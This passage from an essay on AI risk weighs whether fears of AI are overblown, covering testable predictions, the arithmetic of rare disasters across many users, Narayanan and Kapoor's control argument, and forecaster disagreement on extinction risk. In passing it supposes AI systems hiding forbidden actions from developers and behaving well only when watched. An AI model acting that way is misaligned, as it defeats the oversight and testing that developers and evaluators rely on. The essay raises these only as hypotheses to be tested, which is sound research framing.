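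This is a fair objection to a vague claim that AI is exempt from history, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. People who fear AI can make their argument testable by saying which difference matters and what they would expect to see before a catastrophe. For instance, they might predict that more capable systems will more often hide forbidden actions from their developers, and that training will remove the visible cases faster than the hidden ones. Researchers can test both predictions on existing systems.

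Slow adoption also gives less protection against danger than against sudden changes in growth. Growth depends on what most firms do, while a catastrophe might need only one careless or malicious user. Suppose 10,000 organizations have access to a dangerous system and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster within a year is 63 percent, even though almost all of them behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control by limiting what AI systems can do once in use, but they acknowledge that this argument is largely separate from the one about growth, so a reader can accept their economics and still doubt that control will be easy.

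Forecasters disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent and the median AI expert at 3 percent. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer, and the two groups' records on short-range questions don't show which group to believe.

The claim that fears of AI are overblown depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, so the best evidence against it would come from AI itself. If serious incidents per unit of use rose as systems grew more capable, despite developers' attempts to prevent them, past panics about technology would be a poor guide. If far more capable systems worked with little supervision for years, and independent testers with full access found less hidden misbehavior in each generation, people who expect a catastrophe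 should lower their estimates. A few years without serious incidents would be much weaker evidence if testers lacked that access, because a system that behaved well only when watched could produce the same record.
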